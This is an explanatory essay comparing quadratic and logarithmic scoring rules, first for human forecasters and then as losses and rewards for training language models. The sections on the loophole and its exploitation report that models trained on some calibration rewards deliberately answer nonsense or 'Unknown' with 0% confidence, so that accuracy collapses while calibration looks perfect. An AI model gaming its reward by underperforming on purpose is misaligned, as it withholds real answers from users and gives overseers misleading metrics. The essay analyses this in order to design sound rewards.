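*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes this point about the logarithmic rule and recommends clamping (clipping). Its example assumes that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. Limits of about 2% and 98% then minimize expected loss.

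The same limits are best under the quadratic rule, as is the same report of 99% for an event that is certain to happen, because both follow from propriety alone. But the penalty for a confident forecaster who ignores the clerk's errors is far larger under the logarithmic rule.

### The price of rounding up to certainty

The quadratic rule needs no cap, because no forecast can lose more than 1. Selten considered this an advantage. But the rule penalizes false certainty only lightly: a forecaster who believes 95% and reports 100% adds just 0.0025 to her expected loss. When the two rules are scaled to have the same curvature at 50%, the logarithmic rule penalizes the same exaggeration about 30 times as much, even with probabilities clipped at 0.001.

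A charge this small may not outweigh other motives. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), a technical report on rewards in experiments, concluded that the expected payoff from any proper rule is inevitably quite flat around the honest report. Curvature measures how flat it is. Suppose a television station pays a forecaster a bonus of 0.05 times the probability she announces, in the same units as her loss. She raises her report q above her belief p until the slope of her expected loss equals the bonus rate:

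(q − p) G″(q) = 0.05

With the logarithmic rule halved, this leads to the following reports.

| Belief | Report under the quadratic rule | Report under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 98% | 100% | 98.2% |

Under the quadratic rule, the bonus leads forecasters who believe 97.5% or more to report 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, no forecaster with any doubt reports 100%, because the curvature grows without bound. Clipping weakens this protection, since a forecaster whose best report reaches the clipping limit can report 100% with no further penalty.

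### Forecasters who dislike risk

*Scoring rules*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the logarithmic rule may tempt forecasters to err on the side of caution. A forecaster who minimizes expected loss has no reason to do so, but one who dislikes risk does under both the logarithmic and quadratic rules, because moving a report towards 50% brings the losses for the two outcomes closer together.

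Bickel compared the effect under the two rules using a model in which the forecaster receives her score as money and an amount x is worth −e^(−x/R) to her. The constant R is her risk tolerance, roughly the largest sum for which she would accept an even chance of winning that sum or losing half of it.

He scaled each rule to pay 1 for a correct forecast of certainty and 0 for a forecast of 50%. For yes-or-no events, this means multiplying the quadratic loss by 4, measuring the logarithmic loss in bits, and subtracting the result from 1. The best report q for a belief p then satisfies

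q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) ÷ e^(D/R)

where D is the difference between her payments for the two outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, D is 4(2q − 1). Under the logarithmic rule it is log₂(q/(1 − q)), and the equation has a simple solution: she multiplies the log-odds of her belief by R ln 2/(1 + R ln 2). That factor is 0.87 if her risk tolerance is 10 and 0.41 if it is 1.

| Belief | Quadratic, R = 10 | Logarithmic, R = 10 | Quadratic, R = 1 | Logarithmic, R = 1 |
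|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.1% | 67.7% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| 90% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 68.0% | 71.1% |
| 95% | 93.1% | 92.9% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.85% | 99.76% | 96.1% | 94.4% |

Bickel's main finding is that the largest distortion in reports is smaller under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic. With a risk tolerance of 10, reports shift by at most about 3.0 percentage points under the logarithmic rule and 3.6 under the quadratic. He called this somewhat surprising given the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty, and took it as a reason to prefer that rule.

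He also noted an exception for forecasts near 0 and 1, the ones that matter most here, where the quadratic rule distorts reports less. The two rules produce the same shift at a report of 90.4%, which corresponds to a belief of about 93% if R is 10 and 99.6% if R is 1. Beyond that point, the logarithmic rule makes the forecaster more cautious than the quadratic rule does. The quadratic D can't exceed 4, so with R at 10 the forecaster never divides her odds by more than about 1.5, but the logarithmic D has no limit. At the same R, someone who believes the odds are 999 to 1 reports about 670 to 1 under the quadratic rule and 418 to 1 under the logarithmic rule.

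The exception holds however the two rules are scaled, because only the quadratic D is bounded, but the main finding depends on the scale. If the rules have equal curvature at 50%, the logarithmic D is larger for every report other than 50%, so the quadratic rule distorts every uncertain belief less. Bickel defends his scale by arguing that two comparable rules should give the same score as each other for perfect knowledge and for ignorance. That is reasonable, but his case for the logarithmic rule is still weaker than his evidence about extreme forecasts, because the case depends on that choice of scale.

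Both effects are small at ordinary stakes. Bickel calculates that someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 will report a probability within three percentage points of her belief if the logarithmic rule pays less than about $1,400 per nat. Other assumptions about how she values money can give larger shifts. He cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a forecaster with a quadratic utility function, scored by the quadratic rule, believes an event is 90% likely but reports about 64%.

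An experiment by Jensen and Peterson, published in 1973, suggests that the size of the payments affects reports more than the choice of rule does. According to Bickel, they found little difference between people's reports under quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scoring. Making the same change in score worth more did have a significant effect, and tended to lower the probability that people gave to the most likely answer. Bickel's model predicts this pattern, because multiplying the payments by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk tolerance by ten. In the table, that change lowers the report of a forecaster who believes 90% from about 87% to about 70%, while switching rules moves it by at most three points.

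Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, also study larger payments and forecasters who have a financial stake in the event or can hedge. For example, a farmer who would lose her crop in a flood could use her report partly as insurance, overstating the chance of a flood so that she is paid more for her forecast if one comes.

Paying forecasters in lottery tickets removes the effect of risk aversion on the score. If the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, a forecaster wants the highest chance, whatever her attitude to risk. The quadratic reward 1 − (y − q)² lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve directly as that chance. The logarithmic reward has no lower limit, so the scorer must clip it and then rescale it.

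### Prizes for the best score

Many forecasters compete for a prize or a place on a leaderboard, and a proper rule doesn't make honesty the best way to win. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her choice is the same under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, because they always rank two forecasters identically on a single yes-or-no event.

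A heavier penalty for failure doesn't help when only first place counts. Suppose 101 forecasters all believe that each of 20 independent events has a 95% chance. If all of them are honest they tie, and each has about a 1% chance of a prize awarded at random. If one of them reports 100% for every event, she wins outright whenever all 20 happen, which has a 36% chance. Otherwise she loses, and an infinite loss costs her no more than second place would. (A report of 96% would win in exactly the same cases. Slightly understating the probabilities would win only if at least two events failed, a 26% chance.)

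The rule does matter to a forecaster who cares about both her score and her rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model this case and find that she should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. They also show how a decision maker can adjust the reports for this exaggeration.

The curvature of a scoring rule determines how large a prize for the best score must be to make exaggeration worthwhile. If a forecaster believes an event is 95% likely and knows that her only rival will report 99%, reporting just above 99% instead of 95% raises her chance of winning from 5% to 95%. It also adds 0.0016 to her expected quadratic loss, or 0.021 to her expected logarithmic loss after halving. The prize must therefore be worth about 0.0018 under the quadratic rule and about 0.023, or 13 times as much,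 under the logarithmic rule. If she believed 80% and her rival reported 90%, the logarithmic prize would need to be only about twice the quadratic one.

Contestants act on these incentives. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

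Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a forecasting contest picks its winner without chance, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly better than every other report. For a fixed number of events and fixed reports from rivals, a forecaster's report can produce only a finite number of patterns of wins and losses. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some of them must produce the same pattern.

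Their remedy is a weighted lottery. With two forecasters and one event, each wins with probability one half plus half the difference between her reward and her rival's. Under the quadratic rule, if the reports are 80% and 90% and the event happens, the rewards are 0.96 and 0.99, and the first forecaster's chance of winning is 48.5%. If the event doesn't happen, her chance is 58.5%. She can't affect her rival's reward, so she does best by maximizing her own expected reward, which she does by reporting the probability she believes.

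A lottery on one event is close to a coin toss, so it often gives the prize to the worse forecaster. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of picking the most accurate forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, a condition that may fail for elections held on the same day. The method also needs a bounded reward, which the quadratic rule already has but the logarithmic rule has only after clipping.

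### Paying for evidence

So far the forecaster's belief has been fixed. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) ask which rule gives her the strongest incentive to improve that belief. In their model, an expert has to predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin. At first she thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a cost of c per flip.

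After many flips, n of them, the variance of her estimate is about p(1 − p)/n, so her expected regret is about ½ G″(p) p(1 − p)/n. One more flip reduces it by about ½ G″(p) p(1 − p)/n². She stops when this saving no longer covers the cost of the flip, which happens at

n ≈ √(G″(p) p(1 − p) / 2c)

The curvature of the logarithmic rule cancels the factor p(1 − p), so the forecaster makes the same number of flips whatever the coin's bias. Under the quadratic rule, she makes fewer flips as the bias approaches 0 or 1.

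To compare the rules at equal cost, Neyman and colleagues scale them to pay nothing for a report of 50% and an average of 1 to an expert who knows the bias exactly. The quadratic curvature becomes 24, and the logarithmic curvature becomes 5.18/(p(1 − p)). If each flip costs one-millionth of the perfect expert's average pay, the formula gives:

| Bias of the coin | Flips, quadratic | Flips, logarithmic | Typical error, quadratic | Typical error, logarithmic |
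|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,732 | 1,609 | 1.20 points | 1.25 points |
| 90% | 1,039 | 1,609 | 0.93 points | 0.75 points |
| 99% | 345 | 1,609 | 0.54 points | 0.25 points |

The expert gathers more evidence under the quadratic rule than under the logarithmic rule only when the coin lands heads between about 31% and 69% of the time. For a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, she gathers almost five times as much evidence under the logarithmic rule, and her typical error is less than half as large.

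Neyman and colleagues summarize each rule with an index that is proportional to the expert's average error when flips are cheap:

∫ (p(1 − p) / G″(p))^(1/4) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1

The index is 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.279 for the quadratic. The best possible rule has an index of 0.253, so average errors are about 3% above the minimum under the logarithmic rule and about 10% above it under the quadratic. Near certainty, the best rule's curvature grows as (1 − p)^(−1.4), faster than the logarithmic rule's (1 − p)^(−1). Like the logarithmic rule, it has an infinite penalty for a confident failure.

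The gap between the two familiar rules is modest because the index averages over all biases, most of which are far from 0 and 1. For someone buying forecasts of rare disasters, the bottom row of the table is a better guide than the average, but she would need an expert who can afford a very large loss.

The answer can change completely if payments must stay within fixed bounds. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a forecaster who, under such bounds, either makes an effort or doesn't. The rule that best rewards effort has a V-shaped generating function, with all its curvature at a single probability. It is therefore a threshold loss, like the campsite owner's, and rewards the forecaster only for finding out which side of the threshold the probability is on.

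## What each rule teaches a model in training

In machine learning, the quadratic and logarithmic rules also serve as training losses. A training program computes the loss on each example and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce it. The size of the adjustment depends on the slope of the loss, so if a rule is nearly flat around an error, training barely corrects that error.

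### How strongly each rule corrects an error

Many models that predict yes-or-no events first compute a score z, which can be any number, and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and 6.9 gives 99.9%. Training moves z, so what counts is the slope of the loss with respect to z. That is the slope with respect to q, which is (q − y)G″(q) for any smooth proper rule, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is q(1 − q):

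dℓ/dz = (q − y) × G″(q) × q(1 − q)

The logarithmic curvature, 1/(q(1 − q)), cancels the last factor and leaves q − y. The quadratic curvature is 2, which leaves 2(q − y)q(1 − q). If the event does not happen, the slopes are:

| Forecast | Logarithmic slope | Quadratic slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.0196 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.0020 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the correction to the model grows with the error. Under the quadratic rule, the correction is largest when a forecast of two-thirds fails, and it shrinks as failed forecasts become more confident than that. A failed forecast of 99.9% therefore produces less than a hundredth of the correction that a failed forecast of 50% does.

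Suppose a model keeps seeing the same failed example, and each training step moves z by a tenth of the slope. Starting from 90%, the forecast falls to 50% in about 30 steps under the logarithmic rule and about 90 under the quadratic rule. Starting from 99.9%, it takes about 80 steps under the logarithmic rule and about 5,100 under the quadratic rule. A larger step size would speed up learning under the quadratic rule for every example, but the confident mistake would still affect the model much less than uncertain examples do.

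The weak correction comes from combining the quadratic rule with the sigmoid, which is almost flat near 0 and 1. If training adjusted q directly, the quadratic slope at 99.9% would be 1.998, close to its maximum.

### When the label is wrong

Training treats a correct forecast with a wrong label the same way as a confident mistake. Suppose a model gives 99.9% to an event that happened, but the training data record that it didn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the gradient with respect to the forecast's log-odds is 0.999, about twice the gradient at 50%. Under the quadratic rule it is 0.002, about 1/125 of the gradient at 50%. The quadratic rule therefore barely changes the forecast, whether the error is in the label or in the forecast itself.

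With enough training and a flexible enough model, the two rules produce the same forecasts, because wrong labels shift the best forecast by the same amount under both. The choice of rule matters when training stops early, or when the model can fit some examples better only by fitting others worse. A few bad labels can then distort a model trained with logarithmic loss, while training with quadratic loss can leave a few confident errors on correctly labeled examples uncorrected.

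Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, try to get both advantages by adding the two losses together in a small model they designed to route court documents to the right office. They argue that the logarithmic part corrects confident mistakes while the bounded quadratic part keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. This is a reason for the design, not an experimental result, and the slopes support only the claim about the logarithmic part. For a wrong label at 99.9%, the combined pull is 0.999 + 0.002, so the quadratic part does nothing to limit it. The quadratic part does strengthen the pull from forecasts of 50%, from 0.5 to 0.75, which lowers the bad label's relative influence from 2 times to about 1.3 times. Capping or down-weighting the logarithmic part would reduce that influence more.

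### One classifier trained both ways

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a classifier with logarithmic loss and another with quadratic loss, which isolates the effect of the scoring rule. They first had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model answer questions and recorded which answers were right. They then trained the classifier, a separate model built from the same base model, to read each question and answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct.

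The researchers did this once with HotpotQA questions and once with mathematics problems, then tested each classifier on familiar material and on other datasets. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of forecasts.

| Training questions | Training loss | Quadratic loss, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Quadratic loss, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
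|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Logarithmic | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Quadratic | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Logarithmic | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Quadratic | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Models trained with the two losses performed almost equally well on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, logarithmic training did better after HotpotQA and quadratic training did better after mathematics, by similar margins. These two trials show no general advantage for either rule. Training on quadratic loss did not reliably produce the lower quadratic loss.

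The tie is less surprising than it would seem from the slopes alone. Neither HotpotQA classifier could separate right answers from wrong ones very well, so most of their probabilities were probably moderate, and the two rules give similar corrections in that range. The comparison also doesn't measure logarithmic loss at test time, which would most easily show a difference in how the classifiers handle extreme forecasts.

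### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

A language model can also write its confidence as text, next to its answer. Developers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. The reward is calculated directly from the written number, without a sigmoid, so the quadratic rule's correction need not be weak. For a wrong answer, writing 90% instead of 99.9% improves the quadratic reward by 0.19, which is easy to detect. But training can only use this difference if the model occasionally writes a lower number.

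The weakness returns if the reward depends on the model's internal probabilities instead. Antunes and colleagues discuss a scheme in which a model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. The reward is 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that choice. They show that the average training step is exactly half the step for the doubled quadratic loss. A model that gives 99.9% to the wrong option will almost never pick the right one, so it learns slowly. When the correct answer is known, they prefer to train on the loss directly, which avoids the randomness of sampling.

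The usual reward for a language model's answer is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A wild guess costs nothing under this reward, and neither does false confidence. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the quadratic loss of the stated confidence q:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing.

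Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. First, whatever answer the model gives, it expects the most by stating the true probability p that the answer is correct. This follows from propriety, because the stated confidence doesn't affect c. Second, among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct earns the most. The lowest expected quadratic loss is p(1 − p), so the best expected reward is

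p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p.

The method was tested on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The HotpotQA version used for training omits some of the passages that contain the answer, so low confidence is often justified.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
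| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the stated confidence far more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Part of the gain came from asking the model to analyze its own uncertainty in writing, but most came from the reward. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

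These results show that using a proper score is better than using none, but not that the quadratic rule is better than the logarithmic one.

### When a wrong answer earns more

Replacing the quadratic loss in this reward with the logarithmic loss creates a loophole. An honest model still does best by stating p, and its best expected reward is p minus the entropy:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is negative when p is between 0 and about 0.65. A model can guarantee a reward of zero by deliberately writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, because it is then certain to be wrong and perfectly calibrated. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.19 for giving that answer and 0 for writing nonsense.

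The quadratic rule has the same problem if its penalty is too large. For example, if the reward subtracts twice the quadratic loss, the best expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness minus quadratic loss | Correctness minus twice the quadratic loss | Correctness minus logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
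| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If a correct answer is worth λ, the best expected reward is λp + G(p), where G is the scoring rule's generating function. This reward rises with p everywhere only if the slope G′(p) never falls below −λ. The quadratic slope, 2p − 1, is never below −1, so λ = 1 is just enough. Doubling the quadratic loss doubles the slope, so λ must then be at least 2. The logarithmic slope, ln(p/(1 − p)), has no lower limit, so no finite λ is enough for every p.

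Clipping confidence at a minimum of 0.1% keeps the logarithmic slope from falling below −6.91, so making a correct answer worth at least 6.91 closes the loophole. The logarithmic rule is therefore safe if the scorer clips the most extreme reports and the penalty is small enough relative to the value of a correct answer. Halving the penalty, which matches the rule's curvature to the quadratic rule's at 50%, is not enough, because the best expected reward is still negative for answers with less than about a 31% chance of being right.

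A developer may want a model to give up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. If the reward subtracts k times the quadratic loss, with k above 1, giving up is the better choice when the chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k. Setting k to 1.25 would discourage answers with less than a 20% chance of being right. That might suit a medical assistant, but a developer who chose k for another reason would get the same behaviour unintentionally.

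The loophole exists only because the model both chooses the answer and predicts whether it is correct. A rain forecaster has no such loophole because they can't change the weather to improve their score.

### Whether models exploit the loophole

Damani and colleagues compared the two rules on a simple task. The model sees up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and has to predict the next draw. The instructions also allow it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0. After training with the quadratic reward, the model predicted the next draw correctly 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer −1 on nearly every question, with an accuracy of zero and a perfect calibration score.

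The same change of rule had a much smaller effect on HotpotQA. The model trained with the logarithmic reward had an accuracy of 59.5% and a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the quadratic reward. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap in accuracy could be due to chance. The calibration errors were equal on the six other datasets. A likely reason the effect was larger in the simple task is that its instructions described the loophole, whereas on HotpotQA the model had to find it by accident.

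Both experiments changed only the loss, but this also changed the loss's scale, because the logarithmic loss has twice the curvature of the quadratic loss at 50%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, ran a larger set of tests and found that models used the loophole on ordinary datasets. They trained three small language models and reported the fullest results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The datasets were two mathematics collections, BigMath and DeepMath, along with HotpotQA and a version of HotpotQA with two source passages deleted at random, so that some questions lack the evidence they need.

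Brier-1 and Brier-2 subtract the quadratic loss once and twice, respectively, from the reward for correctness, and Log-1 subtracts the logarithmic loss once. Another version subtracts the logarithmic loss with a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, chosen to close the loophole for every confidence the model could state, the lowest being about 0.5%. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model.

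| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier-1 | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier-2 | 31.9% | under 0.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Log-1 | 27.5% | under 0.1% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Small logarithmic | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

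The two rewards without a loophole kept accuracy close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone. The two rewards with a loophole made accuracy collapse completely on DeepMath and fall sharply on the modified HotpotQA, where the losses were proportionally greatest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Comparing Log-1 with Brier-2 is the best test in this table of the effect of the rule's shape, because both have a curvature of 4 at 50%. Log-1 has the higher break-even point (65% versus 50%), and training with it reduced accuracy more on BigMath and the modified HotpotQA. The more obvious comparison, Log-1 with Brier-1, changes the scale as well as the rule.

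The break-even points identify which rewards are vulnerable but don't predict how much damage follows. Under Brier-2, the model kept answering hard BigMath questions it got right only a third of the time. Yet it gave up on nearly all DeepMath questions, including the easy ones, which it could have answered correctly more than half the time. Once a model gives up on almost every question, it probably makes too few real attempts for training to reinforce answering, even where answering would score better than giving up.

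The results for the small logarithmic reward are good evidence that the scale of the penalty matters as well as the rule. This reward did at least as well as Brier-1 on most of these measures and led by nearly three points on hard DeepMath questions, though a difference of that size may not hold up if the training is repeated. Shrinking the penalty also weakens the incentive to be calibrated. With a weight of 0.19, the logarithmic rule has less curvature than the quadratic rule for probabilities between about 11% and 89%, and more outside that range.

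Both rules fail if the reward includes no credit for correctness. In Tan and colleagues' tests, models trained on quadratic or logarithmic loss alone got almost every question wrong. Damani and colleagues saw the same result with the quadratic loss, even though they started from a model they had already trained to answer correctly.

### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

A model that learned perfectly would state the true probability under any strictly proper reward. Real models make errors, and the shape of the reward can influence whether they overstate or understate the probability. Tan and colleagues say that a reward has an overconfidence bias if overstating the probability by some amount always lowers the expected reward less than understating it by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if overstating always lowers it more.

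Brier-1 favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because its quadratic regret is the same for reports equally far above and below the true probability. A reward produces a bias only if its curvature rises or falls steadily as the probability goes from 0 to 1. The Brier-log hybrid, one of the rewards that favor underconfidence, gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported probability. Its curvature is 1/(1 − q), so it puts the most weight on users with high decision thresholds. If the true probability is 80%, a report of 90% has a regret of 0.039 under the hybrid, and a report of 70% has a regret of 0.019.

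The ordinary logarithmic rule doesn't fit on this scale, because it favours reports closer to 50% rather than reports that are consistently lower.

The trained models mostly followed the predicted order. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence fell as the reward moved towards the underconfident end of that order. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, which often failed to produce answers in the required format. On BigMath, Brier-1 and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models.

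The hybrid closes the loophole that gave the model a reason to fail on purpose, but with it, accuracy on the hard DeepMath questions fell from 41.9% to 29.2%. One possible reason is that the hybrid rewards improvement only weakly when the model is usually wrong. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, raising that chance by one percentage point adds 0.010 to the expected reward if only correctness is rewarded, 0.006 under Brier-1 and about 0.004 under the hybrid.

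### Training the confidence alone

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to train the model's confidence but not its answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this with the clipped logarithmic reward described earlier. The model wrote its answer first, and they treated that answer as fixed while training the confidence that followed. Because the model couldn't improve its reward by answering badly, they didn't need to add an extra reward for correctness.

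They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, from 0.448 to 0.115. On a set of common-sense questions it did not improve (0.282 before training, 0.293 after), although the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

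The experiment shows that a logarithmic reward can work well once the loophole is removed. It doesn't show whether a quadratic reward would have worked better, because the researchers didn't train a quadratic version. Damani and colleagues used a quadratic reward to train only the confidence and its accompanying analysis, and reached a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA without losing accuracy. But their model, questions and starting point were all different, so the gap between 0.023 and 0.08 isn't evidence that either rule is better.

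### Dividing rewards by their spread

Forecasts of real events don't have the loophole either, since the model has no control over the outcome. Ye and colleagues used a quadratic reward to train GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search an archive of news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each of 1,028 past events as of several dates before the outcome was known, using only articles published by each date.

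On later events, its doubled quadratic loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of questions on which it favoured the right outcome rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Most of the improvement came from better use of the evidence. Given identical articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower than the original's. The articles the trained model found lowered the loss by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them.

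Ye and colleagues also tested a detail of the training method that can undo the propriety of either rule. In a popular method called GRPO, the model produces a group of responses to the same question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each. This does not change the direction of training on average. The standard version then also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and that step does change what the model learns. With large groups, the model trains towards a distorted probability for each outcome k, proportional to

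p_k / σ_k

where p_k is the true probability and σ_k is the spread of rewards within the group when outcome k occurs. (The method adds a small constant to σ_k to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 90% and the model's reports are all close to 90%. Under the quadratic rule, raising a report by one point lowers the loss by about 0.002 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.018 if it doesn't. The event happens nine times as often as not, but training moves the reports nine times as far when it doesn't, so the two effects balance at 90%. Dividing the losses by their spread makes every move the same size. Upward moves then outnumber downward ones by nine to one, and the reports drift towards 100%.

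Switching to the logarithmic rule does not help, because the ratio between the two pushes at a given forecast is the same for all proper rules. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division, using either a quadratic reward or a floored logarithmic reward, which they had shown to be slightly improper. With both rewards, the division worsened the quadratic and logarithmic scores and left accuracy about the same. It mainly hurt calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme.

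Each of these comparisons keeps the reward fixed and changes only the division, so it shows the effect of the division but doesn't rank the two rules. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both trained without the division, so it can't explain the differences they found between quadratic and logarithmic rewards.
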